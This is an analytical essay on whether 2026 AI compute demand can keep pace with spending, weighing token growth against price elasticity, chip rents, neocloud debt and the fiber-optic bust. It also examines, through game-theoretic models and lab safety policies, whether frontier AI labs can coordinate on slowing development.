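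Fast growth in token counts can give the wrong impression of how much customers value the added usage. On OpenRouter, token use grew 44-fold during 2026 while spending grew 7.6-fold, according to UDN's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), which relays a MarketWatch report. Token counts also exaggerate the need for chips. SemiAnalysis says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can generate 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as the previous Hopper generation did a year earlier.

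Some of the tokens may be worth nothing to the buyer. Glyman gave the example of an employee who spends $1,000 on preparing for weekly meetings. SemiAnalysis argues from its own experience that tokens are worth more than they cost. Its spending on Anthropic's models has reached an annual rate of $10.95 million, and it says this spending helps it win market share. But SemiAnalysis is only one enthusiastic customer, and its business of selling research about AI chips is unusual. The 7.6-fold growth in spending is better evidence because it is based on what customers paid, although OpenRouter may have taken some of that business from other sellers.

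### Slow adoption

The expectation that demand will keep growing depends heavily on agents that work around the clock. Ramp's economists Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens looked for such agents by comparing token use across days of the week. If more agents were working unattended, the weekend's share of tokens should rise. Instead, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. If use were spread evenly over the week, Sunday's share would be 14%. Kharazian and Stevens concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

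Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, offered a broader explanation when he interviewed Glyman. He thinks that models are improving very quickly but that society has more or less reached the limit of what it can absorb.

Sunday's share of use fell, but Sunday use still grew if total use rose more than 1.6-fold over the period, which seems very likely given how fast token volumes were rising. Card data also exclude the labs' own agents, which at OpenAI were already doing several workdays of work per researcher per day. Some companies report agents that never stop, and Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* names them as one reason startups' compute bills are rising even though tokens are getting cheaper.

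I expect slow adoption to delay demand rather than cap it, but even a delay can ruin a company that has borrowed to buy chips.

### What efficiency does to total compute

Better chips and smaller models let the same amount of hardware do more work. Whether this raises or lowers demand for hardware depends on how much more computing people buy when its price falls. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people kept finding new uses for cheaper power. People who expect the same of AI call the effect the Jevons paradox.

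Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of use, ε. When the price falls by 1%, use rises by about ε percent. Suppose that a unit of compute comes to yield e times as much output, and that the price of output falls in proportion, to 1/e of what it was. Use then grows by a factor of e^ε. Each unit of output needs only 1/e as much compute as before, so total compute changes by a factor of

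e^ε × (1/e) = e^(ε−1)

If efficiency triples and the elasticity ε is 1.5, people use 5.2 times as much AI, and total compute rises to about 1.7 times its old level. If ε is 0.7, they use 2.2 times as much, and total compute falls to about 0.7 of its old level. If ε is exactly one, compute stays the same. As long as chip costs and sellers' profit margins don't change much, price falls in proportion to the compute needed per use, so total spending on AI changes by the same factor as total compute. Flat spending is then a sign of flat demand for compute.

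The formula leaves out new uses. When a better model can do work that no earlier model could, people want more AI at every price. If new uses multiply demand by s, total compute is multiplied by s × e^(ε−1). With ε at 0.7, new uses have to add about 40% to demand to cancel the effect of a threefold efficiency gain. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), falling prices themselves cause such a shift, because companies respond to cheaper tokens by adopting more complex agents that use more tokens.

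Chip rents offer some evidence that better models raise demand. In the spring of 2026 the hourly rent of a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks. Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 had coincided with a jump in the B200's price or come just before one.

### Measured elasticities

No available estimate isolates ε for AI as a whole. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared models with different prices and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. That would imply an elasticity of about 0.06, but expensive models tend to be better, which hides much of the effect of price. The study also found signs of the Jevons paradox among cheap, capable models, which developers had built into many more products.

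Comparing companies that sell access to the same open model holds quality constant and gives an elasticity of about 1.1. But a cheaper seller takes some of its traffic from other sellers, so this figure is probably too high for AI as a whole. Estimates based on temporary discounts have the same problem. When OpenAI cut prices on two models for less than three weeks in the summer of 2026, daily use rose 5.6-fold for one and 13.8-fold for the other. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that most of the gain in market share came from other labs.

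OpenRouter has also tracked how total token use responds as prices fall. UDN reports that OpenRouter's measure of this elasticity dropped from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter of 2026 and to 1.2 in the fourth quarter so far. These figures include the effect of new uses, which is hard to remove. The growth figures for 2026 imply that the average price fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. The data fit both an ε of 0.7 and an ε of 1.2. At 0.7, the fall in price accounts for a 3.4-fold rise in use, and new uses and new customers account for a further 13-fold rise. At 1.2, the split is about 8-fold and 5-fold.

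Some forecasters assume a low elasticity. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), which models AI's power needs, uses values between 0.2 and 0.7, on the grounds that compute and electricity are a small part of what AI services are worth.

The recent slowdown in spending led Glyman to say that Jevons paradox "broke". Token spending by Ramp's customers jumped 42% in July 2026, then grew only 1.5% across August and September. In October it rose 1.65%, even though the average price of a token had fallen 21%. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, sees a similar plateau in OpenRouter's data and describes the elasticity as falling toward zero.

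That description goes too far. At an elasticity of zero, spending would fall as fast as prices. If Ramp's 21% figure covers the same month as its October spending figure, use rose by about 29%, which implies an elasticity of about 1.1. Total spending stayed roughly flat as tokens got cheaper. But even flat spending would be a problem for companies that have been more than doubling their stock of chips each year.

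The plateau may not last, as Glyman acknowledged. *Jevons or Bust*, from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, responded to an earlier scare by noting that token use on OpenRouter had flattened in April, June and August of that year and later reached new highs each time. Longer-run spending figures are also stronger than the autumn ones. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, while the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023.

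### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek had earlier put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, at about $5.6 million. Many investors concluded that labs could reach the frontier with far fewer chips than they were ordering and that demand for chips would fall. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27.

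The $5.6 million did not include earlier research and experiments. Denain and Wu found that final runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending, so a cheap final run does not show that a lab's total spending is low. Investors were also assuming, in effect, that ε was below one and that new uses would not make up the difference. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, took the opposite view and posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!"

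Spending then kept rising, and in the third quarter of 2026 the four biggest buyers spent 84% more than a year earlier. We can't tell how much of this growth, if any, came from DeepSeek's efficiency making compute go further, because labs were also building reasoning models and agents, which need more compute at any price. But investors who expected one lab's efficiency gain to lower spending were wrong for at least the next 21 months.

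### When money or power runs out first

Buyers have to pay for chips before the chips earn anything, so growth can stop even while users want more computing power. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, sees this happening among neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, yielded about 18% in late November. The debt of Nscale, another neocloud, grew from $137 million to $5.5 billion in three months. Nvidia cut its commitments to neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion and made them conditional on the neoclouds finding finance. A fund that holds neocloud shares had lost about half its value since the start of the year, according to newmoney's *Sell-off στο AI cloud*.

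Lenders have not withdrawn altogether. In November, two banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave, secured by its chips and tied to a contract with Meta. Credit seems to be available to companies when a rich customer has promised to pay them, but is very expensive otherwise.

Political opposition could also limit the buildout. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports growing opposition to data centers in the United States, where more Democratic lawmakers are proposing to restrict or pause construction.

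A shortage of power or chips would slow the growth of installed compute without weakening user demand, so chip rental prices should rise. But a shortage of money can push those prices down, because labs and startups that can't raise funds stop bidding for chips even if their users want more compute.

### The fiber comparison

The telecom boom of the late 1990s is the best-known case of infrastructure that came into wide use only after its investors had lost their money. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, encouraged by a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about twelvefold a year. Traffic was actually closer to doubling each year. Engineers were also learning to send many colors of light down a single strand, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. Most households still had slow dial-up connections and couldn't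 have used the extra capacity however cheap it became.

Prices collapsed and most of the new fiber lay unused. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and WorldCom followed in July. A Singaporean company later bought a majority of Global Crossing for $250 million. Over the following years, broadband and online video filled much of the spare capacity, which benefited people who had bought it cheaply. The forecasters were right about the internet's importance, but demand came years too late for many of the people who financed the cables, and they were ruined.

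Overbuilding AI chips is more wasteful than overbuilding fiber was. Fiber lasts for decades, so it was still usable when demand caught up, whereas chips that sit idle for five years lose most of their useful life. If AI demand arrived late, the buildings and power connections would still be useful, but the processors would not.

However, the chips have been in heavy use. Rents for Hopper chips rose, although before late 2025 most observers had expected them to drop considerably as Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By the spring of 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Andreessen Horowitz found in October that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports.

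The largest AI buyers can also fund much of their spending from profitable businesses, which most of the failed telecom companies could not do. The neoclouds look much more like those telecom companies.

### Signs that would tell the forecasts apart

Several measures should move in different directions depending on which forecast is right. At the start of December 2026 they were mixed.

| Measure | Latest value | What a slowdown in demand would look like |
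|---|---|---|
| Hourly rents | B200 down 8.8% from November 8 to 24, then a slight recovery | Falls lasting months, for old and new chips alike |
| Multi-year rents | Reported cuts of up to 20%, or 30–40%, within weeks | Similar cuts for the largest buyers |
| Utilization | No regular public figure; some startups are renting out spare chips | Large labs doing the same |
| Contracts | Anthropic reportedly giving up about 50,000 H200s | Labs ending their largest contracts |
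| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.83 at Anthropic, first half of 2026 | A falling ratio as compute grows |

Rents respond fastest, but the autumn decline followed a steep rise. By October, B200 rents had risen 120% since January and H200 rents 160%. If B200 rents were still at the October level in early November, an 8.8% fall would leave them at about twice the January level.

Measures of rent can also differ for the same chip. In mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). World Journal cites TechCrunch's December 3 finding that three rental indices had stayed fairly stable. That would mean the brokers were seeing poorly distributed chips rather than too many chips. However, the indices mostly cover neoclouds and leave out the large cloud companies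 that dominate the market.

Evidence on utilization is mostly anecdotal. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports brokers' accounts of AI startups that had rented too many servers. Yet The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that companies that run models for customers are finding it harder to get enough capacity. Both can be true, because a startup that trains its own models needs many chips during a training run and few afterward.

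The revenue ratio is Anthropic's revenue, $16.3 billion, divided by its compute spending, $8.9 billion. It is available only after a delay and reflects research budgets as well as demand, but it is directly relevant to whether the labs can pay for what they have ordered.

The largest contracts will soon provide a clearer test of demand. Anthropic can leave its main SpaceX contract, which will cost $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, from early 2027. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX cut the rent of Blackwell chips for smaller customers from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. It was also seeking new tenants for 50,000 H200s that Anthropic was giving up. Those chips equal only about 4% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025 and are an older generation, so Anthropic may simply be upgrading. Musk said that Anthropic might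 even want another 10 gigawatts.

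## The case that competing labs will not hold back together

A lab with large compute contracts needs revenue to pay for them whether demand grows or slows. Pessimists about restraint think this pressure, combined with distrust between labs, will keep every lab moving about as fast as it can, even if all their leaders would prefer a slower pace.

### Why a cautious lab expects to lose

The argument assumes that being first is very valuable. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote at OpenAI, explains how an early lead can last. The leader can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do, keep its methods secret, and win customers who then find it costly to switch. The paper calls the value of being first an assumption, because latecomers in many industries do better by building on the leader's research. But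 the prospect of recursive self-improvement gives AI labs, unlike most companies, a further reason to value a lead. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

Caution takes time and computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20% of compute, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models in September for safety and security work. It later cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

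The harm from haste falls on everyone. A car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its buyers, and Askell and colleagues expect AI failures to harm bystanders too. Lawsuits can make a company pay for some of this harm, but no company can pay more than it owns. A lab that could cause a catastrophe therefore has less reason to prevent it than society does.

Promises between labs are also hard to check. OpenAI has published figures on how its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) has changed over time, hoping that labs will adopt a common metric. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

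Finally, each lab may think that it would be the safest leader. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that a lab with this belief will conclude that it should keep going. Its leaders would then expect losing the race to mean a more dangerous world as well as less money. Amodei, for example, argues that Anthropic can do more to move other companies toward safer practices when it leads, although he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

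In 2018 OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a project qualifies.

### The two-lab dilemma

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers show how much each outcome is worth to each lab.

| | B holds back | B races |
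|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

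With these payoffs, trust alone does not give A a reason to hold back. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 3p to A on average, while racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. The advantage of racing is therefore 1 + p, which grows as A becomes more confident that B will hold back, because a restrained rival is easier to beat.

A penalty of more than 2 for racing makes holding back a lab's better choice, whatever the other lab does. If a lab that races has only a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than 4, which is one reason verification matters so much.

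Lab employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### Racing to the Precipice

In the two-lab dilemma, caution is all or nothing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model in which teams choose how much of it to give up:

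- Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- That AI is a success with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anybody causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 2, dropping all precautions makes up half the skill gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

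Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. Suppose that a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ.
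- It was going to win 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, so the loss is ε/n.

The gain and loss are equal when the safety level s is μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the runner-up limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of s, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The runner-up can win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the share of the prize it loses when a rival wins safely. The runner-up does better by undercutting whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader's safety level can be at most Δ/e. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level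 of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. At e = 0.5, the same lead allows 0.6.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the greatest risks. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
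|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and greater enmity between them both raise the risk. Better knowledge of how the teams compare also raises it, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners.

There are exceptions. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. When skill matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

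The result about knowledge concerns what teams know about each other's capability. It does not cover inspections that confirm a rival is taking precautions, which would provide a different kind of information. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

These results depend on several assumptions, including that the race happens once and the winner takes everything. Real labs release new models repeatedly and share the market. Askell and colleagues think AI may be a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead. Labs in such a race still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small, but a lab that loses one round can try again.

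The model is also too optimistic because it leaves out disasters caused by labs that lose the race. A careless lab in third place could cause one.

In the model, the teams also cannot make agreements, and they all have the same level of enmity, e. The assumption about enmity matters a lot because a team that thinks a disaster would be far worse than losing has an e close to zero. With five teams, μ = 2 and full knowledge, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 12%. The model is useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but its percentages are not estimates for real labs.

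### Uncertainty about where the danger lies

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds that labs don't know how much capability is too much, a problem that *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out. The argument is conceptual rather than mathematical, but it draws on experiments about climate change in which players contribute to a common fund and suffer a loss if the total falls short of a threshold. When players don't know where the threshold is, cooperation collapses, even among those who want to cooperate and understand the stakes.

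For example, suppose ten people will each lose $50 unless together they contribute $100. If the other nine have given $90, the last person can save $50 by paying $10. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from $50 to $150, each extra dollar in that range raises the chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth only 50 cents to the person who pays it, so nobody has a selfish reason to contribute. Mengesha emphasizes that uncertainty also makes each player doubt that the others will act.

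If everyone knew that a certain level of capability would lead to disaster, each lab would have a strong reason to stop short of it. As things stand, a lab that slows down gives up something definite for a small and uncertain reduction in risk.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues asked what makes labs more likely to cooperate, by which they mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety. Labs can do this and still compete on everything else. The paper identifies five conditions, four of which correspond to numbers in the two-lab dilemma:

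- **High trust:** each lab is confident that the others will hold back.
- **Shared upside:** mutual restraint is worth a lot (the 3).
- **Low exposure:** a lab that holds back alone doesn't lose much (the 0).
- **Low advantage:** a lab that races while others hold back doesn't gain much (the 5).
- **Shared downside:** the outcome is bad for everybody if all race (the 1).

In 2026, the labs have shared gains and shared risks that favor restraint. Altman said in July that pacing was ["in everyone's interest"](), and leading researchers describe the danger of racing in extreme terms. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Axios reported in September. These are individual views, though, and investors or other executives may think the risk is much lower.

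Labs are highly exposed, at least if they delay for long, because they have compute to pay for and their customers can leave quickly. A short delay may hurt them less than proponents of this argument assume. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its shares were up about 10% that day. Other news may have moved the price, but investors did not obviously punish the company.

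A lab also has much to gain by racing while others hold back. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close, because a small gain in speed can change who is ahead. None of the top three labs had an overwhelming lead in compute at the end of 2025. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, racing for a few months while others wait could give a lab a bigger advantage than it would have in 2019.

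Trust between the labs is low. InfoCom reports that OpenAI complains of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he wrote of it and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Outside evaluators could increase trust by giving each lab better evidence about the others. With the payoffs in the two-lab dilemma, though, more trust would not be enough to make the labs hold back unless exposure or advantage also fell.

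Askell and colleagues think that analyzing a single choice is probably too pessimistic, because labs deal with each other repeatedly and so can build trust and retaliate against a lab that breaks it. But they also warn that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a one-time game, since labs would have less time to respond. Developments in 2026 make that warning more relevant.

### The 2023 letter and promises that depend on rivals

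In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

This fits the pessimists' argument but is weak evidence for it. The labs had not agreed to anything, and nobody had set up a way to monitor a pause. Some of their leaders may have thought a pause was a bad idea even if every lab joined, in which case there was no dilemma to solve.

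The labs' published safety frameworks are better evidence because companies explain their reasoning in them. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

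Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, attributes the new approach to a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists what it will do in three situations:

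| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their "overall risk reduction posture", and delay until it can |
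| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but "not necessarily delay" |

The table has no commitment for a close race against a careless rival, where the dilemma is most severe. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases if that would make its models safer.

These conditions may soon matter in practice. The policy links "highly capable" to a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

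In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, ["we may adjust our requirements"](). It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

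OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, and in late September it was still working on rules for its new safety practices, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its standards when a rival is careless, while part of Anthropic's requires it to raise them when its rivals are careful. Mengesha regards conditional and public commitments as a good basis for coordination, but criticizes provisions that only loosen a lab's obligations. A clause like Anthropic's could help sustain an agreement if labs can see what their rivals are doing.

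Anthropic's change of policy may also have given rivals less reason to rely on a lab's promise to stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi criticizes the company for abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments.

OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six-week delay were both unilateral, which contradicts the simplest version of the dilemma, in which no lab ever holds back alone. Pessimists can reply that labs choose forms of restraint that require little sacrifice. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. It also continued smaller-scale research during its delay, which will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A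 six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### If racing ends in shared disaster

The main objection to the pessimists' argument is that they assume a lab gains by racing even when the race ends in a disaster that harms the winner too. In the two-lab dilemma, a lab that races alone gets 5 whatever happens to the world afterward. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reject that assumption, at least in public. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

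Suppose that the original payoffs apply only if nothing goes wrong and that a disaster costs each lab 20. The chance of disaster is zero if both labs hold back, 10% if one races and 12% if both do. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5. The same calculation gives A these payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 | −2 |
| **A races** | 2.5 | −1.5 |

A now does better by holding back if B does the same, so restraint is stable once each lab expects it of the other. Trust also becomes useful, because A should hold back if it thinks there is at least about a 50% chance that B will.

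But A should still race if it expects B to race, because holding back would reduce the danger only from 12% to 10%. Anthropic uses similar reasoning to argue against pausing alone.

The objection also depends on each lab believing that its own model is dangerous. If a disaster has a payoff of −20, racing alone beats mutual restraint whenever a lab puts its own model's risk below 8%. Suppose each lab thinks its own model carries a 5% risk and its rival's carries 15%. Racing alone then looks better to both, at 3.75 against 3 for mutual restraint, even though they can't both be right about who is safer. Askell and colleagues describe an even worse possibility, in which a company releases a system it considers worse than no system at all because it expects a rival's to be worse still.

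## The case that competing labs can agree on restraint

Very few people decide how fast the frontier labs move, and most of them say publicly that AI could be catastrophic. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026), who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, asks why so many people still consider coordination hopeless. She accepts that an ordinary person would face obstacles but doubts that the heads of the labs face the same ones.

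### A small number of decision-makers

Grace names four leaders who warn of grave danger while racing to build AI: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. If the four talked and all decided they wanted to pause, she thinks they would probably persuade the other people they needed and work out how to enforce the deal. They would also need China's leader, and she asks what stops them from approaching him. She considers them unusually gifted organizers and negotiators who aren't "bringing their A game to this".

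The post consists mostly of questions, some of which the leaders' own statements help answer. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Amodei said at the same meeting that he couldn't slow down because China was building the same technology. If the United States stopped selling China chips, he added, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident that we can work out" that part, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that by September all four men had backed Amodei's plan for pacing. But Amodei still opposes the mutual pause that Grace had in mind.

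One good reply from commenters on Grace's post is that the leaders' power depends partly on other people. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may keep their positions only as long as their labs make progress, and Musk needs capital from people who expect growth. This is a stronger objection to one lab stopping than to all of them stopping, because investors who disliked a joint slowdown could move to a faster lab only if some lab stayed out.

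Another reply is that the leaders may trust their own safety methods and so see a race among careful labs as an ordinary fight for market share. A more cynical commenter suspects the warnings are partly a sales pitch, since investors may take "dangerous" to mean "powerful".

One commenter, who expected no pause, thought the leaders would have to feel afraid before they agreed to one. Axios reported that Altman later called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

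Hassabis has also objected to a long moratorium. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, he argued, a programmer in a garage might afterward have the computing power of today's data centers. Today there are only a few leading actors, and they all know each other. His argument supports Grace in one respect, since it implies an agreement will be harder to reach later.

Some ideas would not need a negotiation. In a June post that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that the lab with the best model stop using it for frontier research while letting everybody else use it. Howard, who opposes slowing down, said that the frontier would then by definition not advance. But a rival could use the model to build a better one. The rival would then have to stop in turn, so the idea works only if every lab that might take the lead makes the same promise.

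### When each lab prefers shared restraint

Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a leader who fears that a race could end in disaster for the winner too may prefer shared restraint to racing alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is sure enough that the other will. For example:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
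| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If lab B holds back, lab A gets a payoff of 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does best by doing whatever B does. Shared restraint and a race are both stable, but both labs prefer shared restraint.

A has to choose without knowing what B will do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 4p to A, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore better only when p is above two thirds. If each lab thinks the other is equally likely to hold back or race, both will race, even though both would rather hold back together.

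As in the earlier example with a shared disaster, whether the real payoffs look like this depends mostly on how dangerous each lab considers its own models. A leader in an assurance game would answer as Hassabis did at Davos, but so might a leader who planned to race, because a racing lab also gains when its rival holds back.

### How a lab could come to trust its rival

A public promise to hold back is still some evidence of a lab's plans if labs that plan to race make such promises less often. Suppose there are 200 possible versions of lab B, 100 that would hold back and 100 that would race, and that 90 of those that would hold back and 60 of those that would race promise to hold back. If B makes the promise, lab A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back rises from 50% to 60% (90 of 150), which is still below two thirds.

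Now suppose inspectors visit the 150 labs that promised. They find nothing wrong at 81 of the 90 restrained labs and at 12 of the 60 racing ones. A clean report on B raises A's estimate of the chance that B is restrained to 81 in 93, or 87%, so A should hold back.

Inspection also limits how much a lab loses by trusting a rival that turns out to be racing. If A can find out quickly that B is racing, it can speed up again before it falls far behind. If this raises A's payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, A needs to be only 50% confident that B will hold back. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and such evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic.

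One lab's confidence in another also depends on whether it thinks the other lab trusts it. Public statements therefore have an advantage over private ones, because each lab knows that the others have heard them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, took the staff statement "Pacing the Frontier" as strong evidence that support for preventing catastrophe was greater than people had thought. He credits its cautious wording, but the statement stopped short of calling for a slowdown, so the signatures are weaker evidence that staff would accept one now.

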